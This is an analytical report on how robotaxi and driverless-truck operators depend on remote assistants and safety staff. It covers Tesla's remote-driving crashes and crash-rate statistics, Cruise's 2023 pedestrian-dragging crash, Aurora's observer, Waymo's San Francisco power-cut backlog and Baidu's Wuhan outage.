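Robotaxi companies must file crash reports with NHTSA, and until May 2026 Tesla blacked out the description of every crash as confidential business information. Tesla argued that competitors could use the reports to judge its progress, which would harm it financially. Other operators, including Waymo and Zoox, published full accounts. When Tesla released its descriptions, two of the first 17 were of crashes that happened while a person was driving the car remotely.

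In the July 2025 crash, a Model Y stopped at the right side of an Austin street and did not resume driving. The monitor asked for support, and a remote operator took over, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. The car had no passengers, but Tesla reported a minor injury.

In January 2026, another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. The car had stopped, and the operator who took over drove it straight into a temporary construction barricade at 9 miles per hour, scraping the front left side.

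The third crash happened in Houston in May. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road, and a remote operator was helping it out when it went onto a grassy slope. The operator kept going and hit what Tesla called "a hidden tree stump" at 2 miles per hour. Nobody was hurt. According to Electrek, this was the first report in which Tesla listed a remote operator in the form's driver field. In the version of the barricade report shown on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, that field reads "None".

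The newsletter Motorhead counted five Tesla crashes through September in which a remote operator was driving, three of them after 22 January. In four, Tesla wrote that the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. It gave no reason in the fifth. Tesla left the remote operator out of the driver field in two of the five reports, so a search of that field alone would miss them. Motorhead also checked more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 and found none in which a remote operator was driving.

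Every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek pointed out, because companies file these reports only when there is a crash. Tesla's operators may have freed hundreds of other cars without one. Still, five of the 43 robotaxi crashes that the newsletter counted happened during remote driving, a large share for something Tesla does only at low speed and presumably for short distances. If remote driving made up 1% of the roughly 2.8 million miles that the fleet had driven with and without monitors, its crash rate would be one per 5,600 miles, against one per 65,000 for all driving. Part of that gap would arise because operators take over only when the car is already in an awkward place, often next to the thing they then hit.

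Delay could have contributed. Markey's staff cite research that puts the danger threshold at 300 milliseconds. In that time, a car travelling at 8 miles per hour moves just over a metre, which is a lot beside a kerb. In Houston, where the car was moving at 2 miles per hour, the operator's limited view was probably the greater problem, since somebody standing on the grass might have noticed the stump.

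The two Austin crashes also show how monitors and remote staff depended on each other. In both, the monitor in the car, not the software, noticed that the car was stuck and called for help. With the monitors gone, either the software must detect when the car needs help or a remote worker must be watching. Tesla has not explained which it relies on. Both collisions happened even though a monitor was in the car while a remote worker drove.

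The newsletter presents the five crashes as a challenge to Tesla's claim to Level 4 but concedes that they do not disqualify it. This is correct because a remote person may drive a Level 4 vehicle after a safe stop, and in at least three of the crashes the car was already stationary. It is less clear whether it had stopped somewhere safe. In one case, Tesla describes the software performing the fallback that Level 4 requires. In December 2025, a car punctured a tyre on uneven pavement and began to pull over on its own, though the flat tyre touched the kerb on the way.

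### Crash rates with and without monitors

Calculating a crash rate for the period with monitors requires estimating the mileage. Tesla reported 250,000 miles in the autumn of 2025 and about 700,000 paid miles through November. DSHR's Blog (2026) and Fortune (2026) both give an extrapolated total of about 800,000 miles by mid-January, with 14 reported crashes.

Motorhead counted 24 driverless crashes in nearly two million miles from 22 January through September, and 19 crashes with monitors over the life of the service. Other evidence supports both the driverless mileage and the crash count fairly well. Tesla's own totals imply that its mileage grew by roughly 17% to 22% a week between late July and 3 September, and at that rate it would have reached 1.8 to 2.2 million miles by the end of September. Motorhead lists three driverless crashes in May, and Electrek independently described three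 that month, in Houston, Dallas and Austin. In November Loynds put the total at over 40 robotaxi incidents, which agrees with Motorhead's 43. The split between cars with and without monitors is less certain because Tesla fills in the operator field inconsistently.

Crashes are rare enough for chance to matter. If a fleet had a constant risk and drove the same distance again, it would not have exactly the same number of crashes. The standard (Poisson) calculation for rare, independent events gives the range of underlying rates that fit each count:

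| | With monitors | Without monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 22 January to September 2026 |
| Crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Miles, approximate | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Miles per crash | 57,000 | 83,000 |
| 95% interval | 34,000 to 105,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

The cars without monitors crashed about 30% less often per mile, but their true crash rate could be anywhere from about 65% lower to about a third higher than that of the cars with monitors. The figures therefore don't show that removing the monitors made the cars more dangerous, or that the software had improved enough to make up for the loss of the monitors.

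The two periods also differ in ways that statistical intervals don't account for, most importantly because the early cars carried a monitor. The early crash rate measures the software with a person ready to stop the car, and Tesla has never published how often that person prevented a crash. Without the monitor, the software might have crashed much more often than once per 57,000 miles.

The roads differ too. Tesla chose where to remove the monitors and had good reason to start where driving was easiest. As of the summer, according to Electrek, it had not driven higher-speed routes without someone in the car. However, the later fleet covered more cities and eventually drove all night, which may have made its driving harder. Its software also kept changing.

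The two mileage figures also measure different things. The early one counts only paid miles, though many of the early crashes happened with no passenger aboard. Waymo's cars in California drive nearly half their miles without passengers. If Tesla's did the same, their total mileage was almost twice the paid figure, and the early crash rate was about half what it seems. The driverless fleet would then appear to have a higher crash rate than the cars with monitors.

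NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* that reports may be incomplete or unverified and that companies' access to crash data affects what they file. For example, an employee in the car would notice a scrape that cameras might miss.

Tesla's mileage figures suggest that its driverless cars crashed less often per mile in August and September than before. The newsletter's headline, by contrast, says the robotaxis have become less safe, and the text below it says crashes rose faster than miles. The driverless cars had nine crashes in a little over 400,000 miles by the end of July, or about one per 45,000 miles. In August and September they had 15 more in roughly 1.5 million miles, or about one per 100,000. With counts this small, the improvement could still be luck.

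Comparisons with human drivers are harder still. Fortune compared the early rate of one crash per 57,000 miles with two estimates for human drivers: one minor collision per 229,000 miles, from Tesla's own safety reports, and one crash per 500,000 miles, from NHTSA. On the second estimate, Tesla's cars crashed more than eight times as often as people. But the robotaxi count includes trivial bumps. IIHS researchers found that only 22% of automated vehicles' crashes were worth a call to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla's 24 driverless crashes, about five would remain, or one per 380,000 miles. With so few crashes, the uncertainty interval runs from about 170,000 to 1.2 million miles per crash, which includes both human estimates.

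Electrek had earlier divided Waymo's mileage by its number of entries in the same federal file and got one crash per 98,600 miles, which is also within the interval for Tesla's driverless cars. Raw crash counts are therefore not yet enough to tell the two companies apart, although Waymo has a far longer record and far better evidence on serious crashes.

Tesla's descriptions of the crashes are more useful than the totals. In nine of the 17 crashes through March, another road user, or in one case a dog, ran into the Tesla. Several drivers hit it from behind while it waited at a light or a stop sign. In the other eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, including the fence and the barricade. When the software was driving, it hit a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, two kerbs and the bed of a parked tow truck. These collisions were slow and mostly harmless, but they suggest that the software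 has trouble with small or oddly placed objects. In May 2026 a car in Dallas turned into a parking lot and hit a chain across the entrance, eight months after a car in Austin had done the same.

More serious harm has been rare so far. In September a car carrying two riders in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour near a work zone, and one rider later reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. It is not clear that a monitor would have prevented this. Dangerous driving also does not always cause a crash. On 9 October NHTSA began reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to videos, but NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries, and the claim remains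 an allegation.

### What two million miles can show

The case for robotaxis is ultimately that they will kill fewer people than human drivers do. About 1.1 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a fleet would average 0.02 deaths over two million miles, so it would almost certainly have none even if its software were several times worse than a human driver.

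To estimate how far a fleet would have to drive, suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of no deaths in n miles is then e^(−λn). If the fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is the λ for which this chance is 5%. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

With no deaths in two million miles, the upper bound on the death rate is 1.5 per million miles, or 150 per 100 million. That rules out only software more than about 136 times as deadly as the average driver. Lowering the bound to the average driver's rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles would take about 273 million miles without a death.

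Even those 273 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. Over that distance, software exactly as safe as people would cause three deaths on average and would have a 5% chance of causing none. The chance would be 22% for software twice as safe and 74% for software ten times as safe. If one person did die, the required distance would rise to about 430 million miles. A company can therefore quickly prove that its cars are no worse than human drivers only if they are much better, and a fleet that was only as safe as people would need far more driving.

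Less severe crashes happen more often, so their rates can be estimated from fewer miles, which is why Waymo's safety case rests mostly on injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark implies that average human drivers would have about 0.2 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles. Over two million miles, they would average 0.43 such crashes and have none about 65% of the time, so this measure too needs many more miles than Tesla has. For ordinary reported crashes, two million miles is enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about 1.6 either way. That is useful for tracking whether the cars improve, though most of those crashes are minor.

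Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026. At September's pace of about a million miles a month, Tesla would need more than 22 years to reach 273 million. If its mileage kept growing by 17% a week, it would get there in about seven months, but no company can add cars at that rate for long without running short of cars, depots or riders. Tesla would also have to keep its software and remote staffing much the same throughout, or the early miles would come from a different system from the one on the road.

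## Cruise and Aurora: human backup put back after removal

Companies that remove staff from their vehicles sometimes have to put them back. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, went back to safety drivers after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 and California suspended its permits. Aurora put an observer in the driver's seat of its driverless trucks in 2025 because the trucks' manufacturer asked for one.

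### How many people Cruise needed

Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them the following June. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 400 cars and 1.5 workers per car, and that the workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles.

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied on the online forum Hacker News. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, and the company then told CNBC that a session typically occurred every four to five miles. Cruise thus largely confirmed the frequency but disputed what it meant. In the fuller reply in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, Vogt said that the software often opened a session before it was certain to need help. He said many sessions ended before a person had looked,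 and many others were quick confirmations that the car could proceed.

These figures are consistent with each other. A car averaging 12 miles per hour would open a session every 20 to 25 minutes, and sessions taking up 2% to 4% of that time would last between 24 seconds and a minute each. One assistant working without a break could therefore have covered 25 to 50 cars. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that Cruise employed one for every 15 to 20, which left some spare capacity for busy periods. Waymo had about 43 cars per assistant in 2026. Outsiders can't make the same calculation for today's operators, which withheld the necessary figures from Senator Markey's office.

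Remote assistants made up at most a fifth of the 1.5 workers per car. Filling one post around the clock takes about 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so one post per 15 to 20 cars comes to between 0.2 and 0.3 employees per car. The other workers presumably did jobs that a taxi driver normally does, such as charging and cleaning the car or dealing with a breakdown, and jobs that only a driverless fleet creates, such as fetching a stranded car.

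A conventional taxi on the road for 12 hours a day needs about 2.1 full-time drivers. Cruise used roughly a quarter less labour than that if the figure of 1.5 workers per car includes everyone on the payroll, but more labour than a taxi with a driver if it includes only the people on duty at any one time. At an assumed $80,000 a year per worker, the staff would have cost $120,000 per car per year, not far below the newspaper's price of $150,000 to $200,000 for each car.

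Wages were still a small part of Cruise's losses. The same assumption gives about $48 million a year for 600 workers, while GM was spending $588 million a quarter on the company. Cruise may also have hired ahead of its planned expansion, which would have made the ratio worse than in a larger fleet. But the figures support Vogt's remark that reducing remote assistance much further would bring no "huge cost benefit", since remote assistants made up at most a fifth of Cruise's operations staff.

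### The crash of 2 October 2023

The fullest account of the crash is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission. Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024), a scholar of automated driving law, noted that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the same material to work out what Cruise should have done differently.

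At 9:29 p.m. a woman crossing Fifth Street against the signal stopped in the road, and a Nissan with a human driver struck her at about 22 miles per hour. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver in the Cruise car's position would probably have hit her too. What happened next is a different matter:

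| Time after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car is moving at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops |
| 1.83 seconds | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote assistants in Arizona connect to the car |
| 5.8 seconds | The software detects a slipping wheel and begins to stop the car |
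| 8.8 seconds | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |
| 2 minutes | A bystander's call reaches emergency dispatchers |
| 8 minutes | Emergency crews ask the assistants, through the car, to keep it still |

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision partly based on where the car seemed to have been hit. It had failed to track the woman's position accurately and classified the frontal collision as a side one, so the car tried to pull out of traffic instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its onboard map misplaced the edge of that lane. It stopped after 20 feet only because a wheel was spinning against the woman's body, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have travelled up to 100 feet.

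The car badly worsened her injuries when it tried to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, as a Level 4 vehicle should.

Fortune (2024) wrote that Quinn Emanuel's investigation couldn't settle exactly what the remote assistants saw. They were contractors, and nobody had been watching the car before the crash. Cruise interviewed them more than a week later. According to the interviewer's notes, one had seen the woman "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two only after Cruise's layoffs that December. One declined to speak to the law firm and the other did not answer.

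Cruise told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the car moved on its own while the assistants were connected, and that they gave input only after its final stop. Even an assistant who understood the scene at once would have had about four seconds to act, on slightly delayed video. One of Cruise's draft answers for federal regulators linked the pullover to the assistants having classified the crash as minor. That can't be the cause, because the car set off a twentieth of a second after stopping, before anyone could have classified the crash.

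The assistants' classification did affect the later response. Based on their report, Cruise first graded the crash as a minor collision, and it took two hours to raise it to the most serious level. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services.

A safety driver would very probably have prevented the dragging. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman goes further, arguing that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, for business and publicity reasons, despite ample warning from repeated interference with emergency crews. The crash alone is weak evidence for that, because Cruise said it was the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. Koopman's narrower recommendation, that a car should wait briefly for a remote assistant before moving after a collision, is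 harder to dispute. Koopman suspects that Cruise designed its cars to move because stranded robotaxis had been criticized so much for blocking traffic.

### Suspension, safety drivers and closure

On 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams raised the question of voluntarily grounding the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the evidence did not justify grounding the cars, given their overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

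Three weeks later, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to deploy and test driverless cars, with immediate effect (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The DMV gave two reasons: the car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely to incidents involving a pedestrian, and the company had failed to disclose the pullover at a meeting on 3 October. The state's Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's right to carry passengers in driverless cars (CalMatters, 2023).

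More than 100 Cruise employees knew of the dragging before that meeting. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video, and Quinn Emanuel thought this likely. But an unreliable internet connection may have hidden the end of the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The law firm found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead, and called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". That judgment relies heavily on the second ground for the suspension. The first concerned a real defect, which Cruise admitted when it recalled 950 driving systems in November, so a more candid company might also have lost its permits.

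The suspension still allowed Cruise to test with safety drivers in California. On 27 October the company also paused driverless operations everywhere else, including in Arizona and Texas, where the DMV had no authority over its cars. Cruise said no new incident had prompted the pause and that it wanted to rebuild public trust. Its software update was meant to keep a car stationary after a crash like the one in October. Vogt resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its staff.

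In 2024 Cruise put cars back on the road with people at the wheel, starting in the Phoenix area. It never reopened its driverless service to the public. The crash set Cruise back by at least a year, but GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 for commercial reasons, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition.

### Aurora's observer

On 1 May 2025, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston for Uber Freight and Hirschbach Motor Lines with no one in the driver's seat, according to Trucking Dive. An observer rode in the back of the cab on some trips. On 16 May, chief executive Chris Urmson announced that the observer would move to the driver's seat.

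Urmson (2025) explained in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that Paccar, which built the trucks, had asked for a person in that seat "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". He did not name the parts. Paccar may have been wary of the project earlier. Axios noted in *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) that the logo of Paccar's Peterbilt brand was missing from Aurora's first driverless truck.

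An observer could not reach the controls from the back of the cab but could steer and brake from the driver's seat. Urmson nevertheless wrote that the observer "will not operate the vehicle" and that Aurora's software remained responsible for all the driving, including pulling over if something failed. *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Insurance Journal, reported that the observer would be able to intervene if needed.

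Both statements can be true, because one is about duty and the other about ability. Someone who can take over but, unlike a safety driver, has no duty to watch the road is a passenger, and the truck remains at Level 4. Outsiders can't tell by looking at the cab whether the person is a passenger or a safety driver, and it would be odd to put someone there for safety and expect them not to act in an emergency. Tesla's monitors in Austin raised a similar question when some of them apparently sat behind the wheel.

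Urmson argued that safety did not require an observer. The argument rested mainly on Aurora's safety case, which covered nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. Urmson also cited more than 6,000 driverless miles, but that is too few to prove much. Even if the trucks had no crashes in that distance, the true rate could have been as high as one every 2,000 miles. The safety case is the better evidence, though outsiders had to rely on Aurora's account of it. Paccar, the manufacturer, was also concerned about the truck rather than the software. Software that can pull over safely still depends on working brakes and steering, which Paccar knew better than Aurora did.

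Aurora did not run trucks without observers again until the summer of 2026, when it used trucks from another manufacturer, International. It introduced the second generation of its hardware on them in July. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) describes the hardware as cheaper and designed to last a million miles. *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reports that these trucks can run with nobody aboard. Fourteen months after Paccar's request, the article added, neither Paccar nor Volvo had approved operation without observers in its own trucks.

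Aurora's system had driven nearly 440,000 miles by the end of June and was operating on ten routes across the southern United States by July. A person was probably aboard for much of that distance, since the first-generation trucks normally carried observers. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system. The engineering firm Roush, which installs the hardware, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

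In August, Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to overturn the rules under which they were issued (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The state's staged rules require Aurora to start again there with safety drivers, a stage it has already left in Texas.

### Who could force a reversal

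California's DMV acted against Cruise after a serious injury, and the DMV had to publish its reasons. Paccar acted before anyone was hurt, and the public learned only that some parts were prototypes. A manufacturer can act sooner and more cautiously than a regulator because it can withhold its cooperation without having to prove anything, and it has a reputation to protect if one of its trucks crashes. However, an operator can avoid this check by changing suppliers. Aurora's first trucks cleared to run without observers came from International, and nobody outside the companies can judge whether Paccar was too cautious or International not cautious enough.

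The companies were the least willing to reverse course. Vogt declined to ground the fleet the day after the crash, and Urmson announced the observer while insisting that the truck didn't need one. Cruise voluntarily paused its cars in other states only after California had suspended its permits and federal investigators had opened an inquiry.

Both companies could bring a person back quickly because their vehicles still had a driver's seat and a steering wheel. Tesla could not do the same with its Cybercabs. If a regulator or supplier demanded a safety driver, Tesla would have to refit the cars or take them off the road.

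## The San Francisco power cut and the problem of rare situations

A small remote team can serve a large fleet because the cars rarely need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Many of Waymo's cars in the city needed help at once, and they sent more requests than the company's remote assistants could answer in time.

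### Dark signals

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes the software also asks a remote assistant to confirm that the car may go, and the car waits for the answer. Three days after the power cut, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service and that they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed.

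The company gave more detail on 30 January in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. A judge had reprimanded it for refusing to disclose how often its cars stopped, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, the threshold at which the commission counts a car as unable to go on without outside help. Some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. Over 96% ended with the car driving on under its own software. That share is a poor measure of how much help the cars needed, because it also counts a car that drives on after an assistant answers its question. Waymo's staff or first responders had to fetch the others, at least 63 by the count of SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

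The city's records add what happened to everyone else. They appear in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the same commission on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. Together the two filings give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
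| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for a call near Natoma and 7th Streets. A disabled Waymo stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking Grant Avenue near a fire. Ten minutes later they are still on hold |
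| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo blocked public transport, causing one delay of 41 minutes. First responders moved at least four driverless cars, while Waymo knew of two. The agency thinks its counts are too low because its staff had more urgent work than recording robotaxi incidents.

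The city's dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo by telephone. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on hold for most of a 53-minute call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself. The hotline's problems predated the December power cut. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

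Koopman called the December episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, and the timeline supports the description. The software could cross dark intersections, but Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service after the surge began, and it let trips in progress continue so that riders would reach their destinations. Smith noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers one car's question at a time can't clear such a jam, because somebody has to look at the whole street and free the cars in the right order.

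Waymo has since changed its software and procedures. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, and staff can mark a district as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. At a hearing on 2 March, the company told city supervisors that it had trained its hotline staff further and now sorts problems by urgency. It apologised, but would not tell them how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would be able to respond faster. Fewer checks will shorten the queue, but they could also make crossings riskier if assistants often used to tell cars at dark signals to stay put. Waymo has not said how often they did.

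### How many questions 70 people can answer

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, which together drove more than four million miles a week, or roughly 23,800 miles an hour. If each request takes *t* seconds, 70 people working without a pause can answer 70 × 3,600 / *t* requests an hour. Waymo has said only that an exchange takes seconds on average, so the table tries a short time and a long one:

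| Time per request | Most requests per hour | Fleet miles per request | Wait for the last of 1,000 cars asking at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 8,400 | 2.8 | about 7 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,400 | 17 | about 43 minutes |

The middle columns give upper limits on how often the cars could ask for help. If the cars asked more than once every 2.8 miles, 70 people could not keep up, even if they answered each request in half a minute. The true rate must be well below that, because assistants take breaks and answer only the types of question they have qualified for, and some spend their time on collisions and police calls.

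On an ordinary day such a pool works well, and far better than having one person help one car. Suppose that requests arrive independently, that each takes 30 seconds on average, and that the assistants are busy 80% of the time. By the standard formula for queues with many servers (Erlang C), only about one request in 20 has to wait, usually for a couple of seconds.

The formula fails when requests have a common cause. If they exceed capacity by even 10%, a backlog of 840 requests builds up in an hour, and a car that asks at the end of that hour waits six minutes. The total work on 20 December was probably modest. At 30 seconds for each of the 7,000 crossings, it would have taken 58 hours, or 50 minutes for 70 people, which would have been easy if spread over the afternoon. But a car that gets its answer at one dark signal soon reaches the next and may ask again, so the same cars kept the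 queue long, and the assistants also had other cities to serve.

A larger fleet makes this worse even if its software improves. Suppose Waymo has its planned 20,000 cars and an earthquake makes 5,000 of them ask for help at the same time. With 70 assistants and half-minute answers, the last car would wait about 36 minutes, and cutting that to seven would take 350 assistants. The number of assistants needed depends on how many cars ask for help at once, however rarely they ask on a normal day. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the same worry about earthquakes, floods and fires, and noted that the power cut had also knocked out cellular networks.

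### Wuhan

Adding more remote assistants doesn't help if the cars can't reach them. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, the Chinese internet company Baidu's robotaxi service, began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and sent officers along with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure and said nobody was hurt. In a video that The Express Tribune (2026) cited, a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped.

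One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told the news site Jiemian that his car stopped on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road and that a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer, and after half an hour a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the reason. The Republic reported that another passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, and nobody came. The doors opened, but some riders were afraid to step out into the traffic. Videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind.

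Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. This is an inference from so many cars stopping together, and Baidu had not explained the cause when the article appeared. The recorded message is consistent with it, as is Lu's statement that the car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. If Zhu is right, the car's fail-safe response was to stop in a live lane and wait for help, whereas Zhu said it should pull over to the roadside.

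A few weeks later China suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles. The suspension also stopped competitors, including Pony AI and WeRide, from expanding, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). In San Francisco the cars could still drive but the people helping them were overwhelmed, while in Wuhan the connection itself had probably failed. In each city, the cars stopped together because they all depended on a single company's staff or servers, which human drivers do not.

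### Why new situations keep turning up

A robotaxi meets a few situations constantly and many others very rarely. Engineers call the rare ones the long tail. Each is unlikely on any given trip, but a big fleet makes so many trips that it runs into some of them every day. Koopman told Business Insider that once a fleet passes about a hundred cars, a company can no longer ignore things that used to be too rare to matter, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*.

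The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet in the log of past events. It needs only that log, sorted into kinds. If the log holds *N* events and *N*₁ of them are the only one of their kind, the chance is about *N*₁/*N*.

This is because an event picked at random from the log can stand in for the next event. The probability that it is the only one of its kind in the log is *N*₁/*N*. So if 200 of 10,000 logged requests for help were the only ones of their kind, about 2% of new requests will be unlike any before them. A fleet that sends 10,000 requests a week would encounter around 200 new kinds of problem the following week.

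The estimate assumes that future events will come from the same mix as past ones. This is a poor assumption for a company that keeps expanding into new cities, freeways and winter conditions, so a log from Phoenix will understate how often new situations arise in Denver. The estimate also depends on how engineers sort events, since they can count two sets of road works as one kind or as two. And it gives harmless oddities the same weight as dangerous ones.

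Some of Waymo's problems in 2026 seem to have come from rare situations. On the Fourth of July, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks, and when they tried to leave, Waymo's cars blocked intersections and held up some people for over three hours. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that at least two cars drove over exploding fireworks and one caught fire. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, which found that Waymo's cars had disrupted emergency work and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

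Other problems had already happened many times. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in May after a software patch failed to stop them driving into flooded roads, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The storm that left a Waymo blocking the flooded intersection at Oak and Cole came six months later. Waymo also recalled its cars in June for driving into closed freeway lanes. It suspended freeway rides and then restored them, but its cars entered closed lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November, and that within days three cars had driven into lanes marked as closed by cones.

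The Good–Turing estimate applies only to kinds of events that have not been seen before, and the floods and lane closures were familiar by then. Waymo had also encountered unlit traffic signals before December 2025, though never so many at once. Trouble with familiar situations is probably worse news for the company than trouble with many new ones. Koopman asks whether operators can fix problems as fast as they find them, and so far they have not done so for floods and construction zones.

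### When total help falls

A simple model shows how fast requests must decline for a growing fleet to need fewer assistants. If cars make *r* requests per mile and drive *M* miles a week, assistants receive *r* × *M* requests a week. Suppose that requests per mile fall as some power of mileage, so that *r* is proportional to *M*^(−*a*). Total requests are then proportional to *M*^(1−*a*), and the outcome of tenfold growth depends on *a*:

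| Value of *a* | Requests per mile after tenfold growth | Total requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no improvement) | unchanged | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 (falling with the square root of mileage) | 32% of before | 3.2 times as many |
| 1 (falling in proportion to mileage) | 10% of before | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 3% of before | about a third as many |

On the square-root assumption, Waymo's growth from 3,000 to 20,000 cars would raise the number of assistants on duty from 70 to about 180, provided mileage per car and time per request stayed the same. Each assistant would then cover 110 cars, up from 43 now. Waymo would need more than twice as many remote workers, even though each car needed far less human help. The material fall in requests per mile that Waymo reported to Markey is compatible with every row but the first.

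### Work that better driving does not remove

Koopman predicts in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that companies will not get rid of the human driver completely this decade, and probably not in the next. He thinks they can realistically aim to reduce the time people spend on each car, without reducing it so far that a bad crash puts the company out of business.

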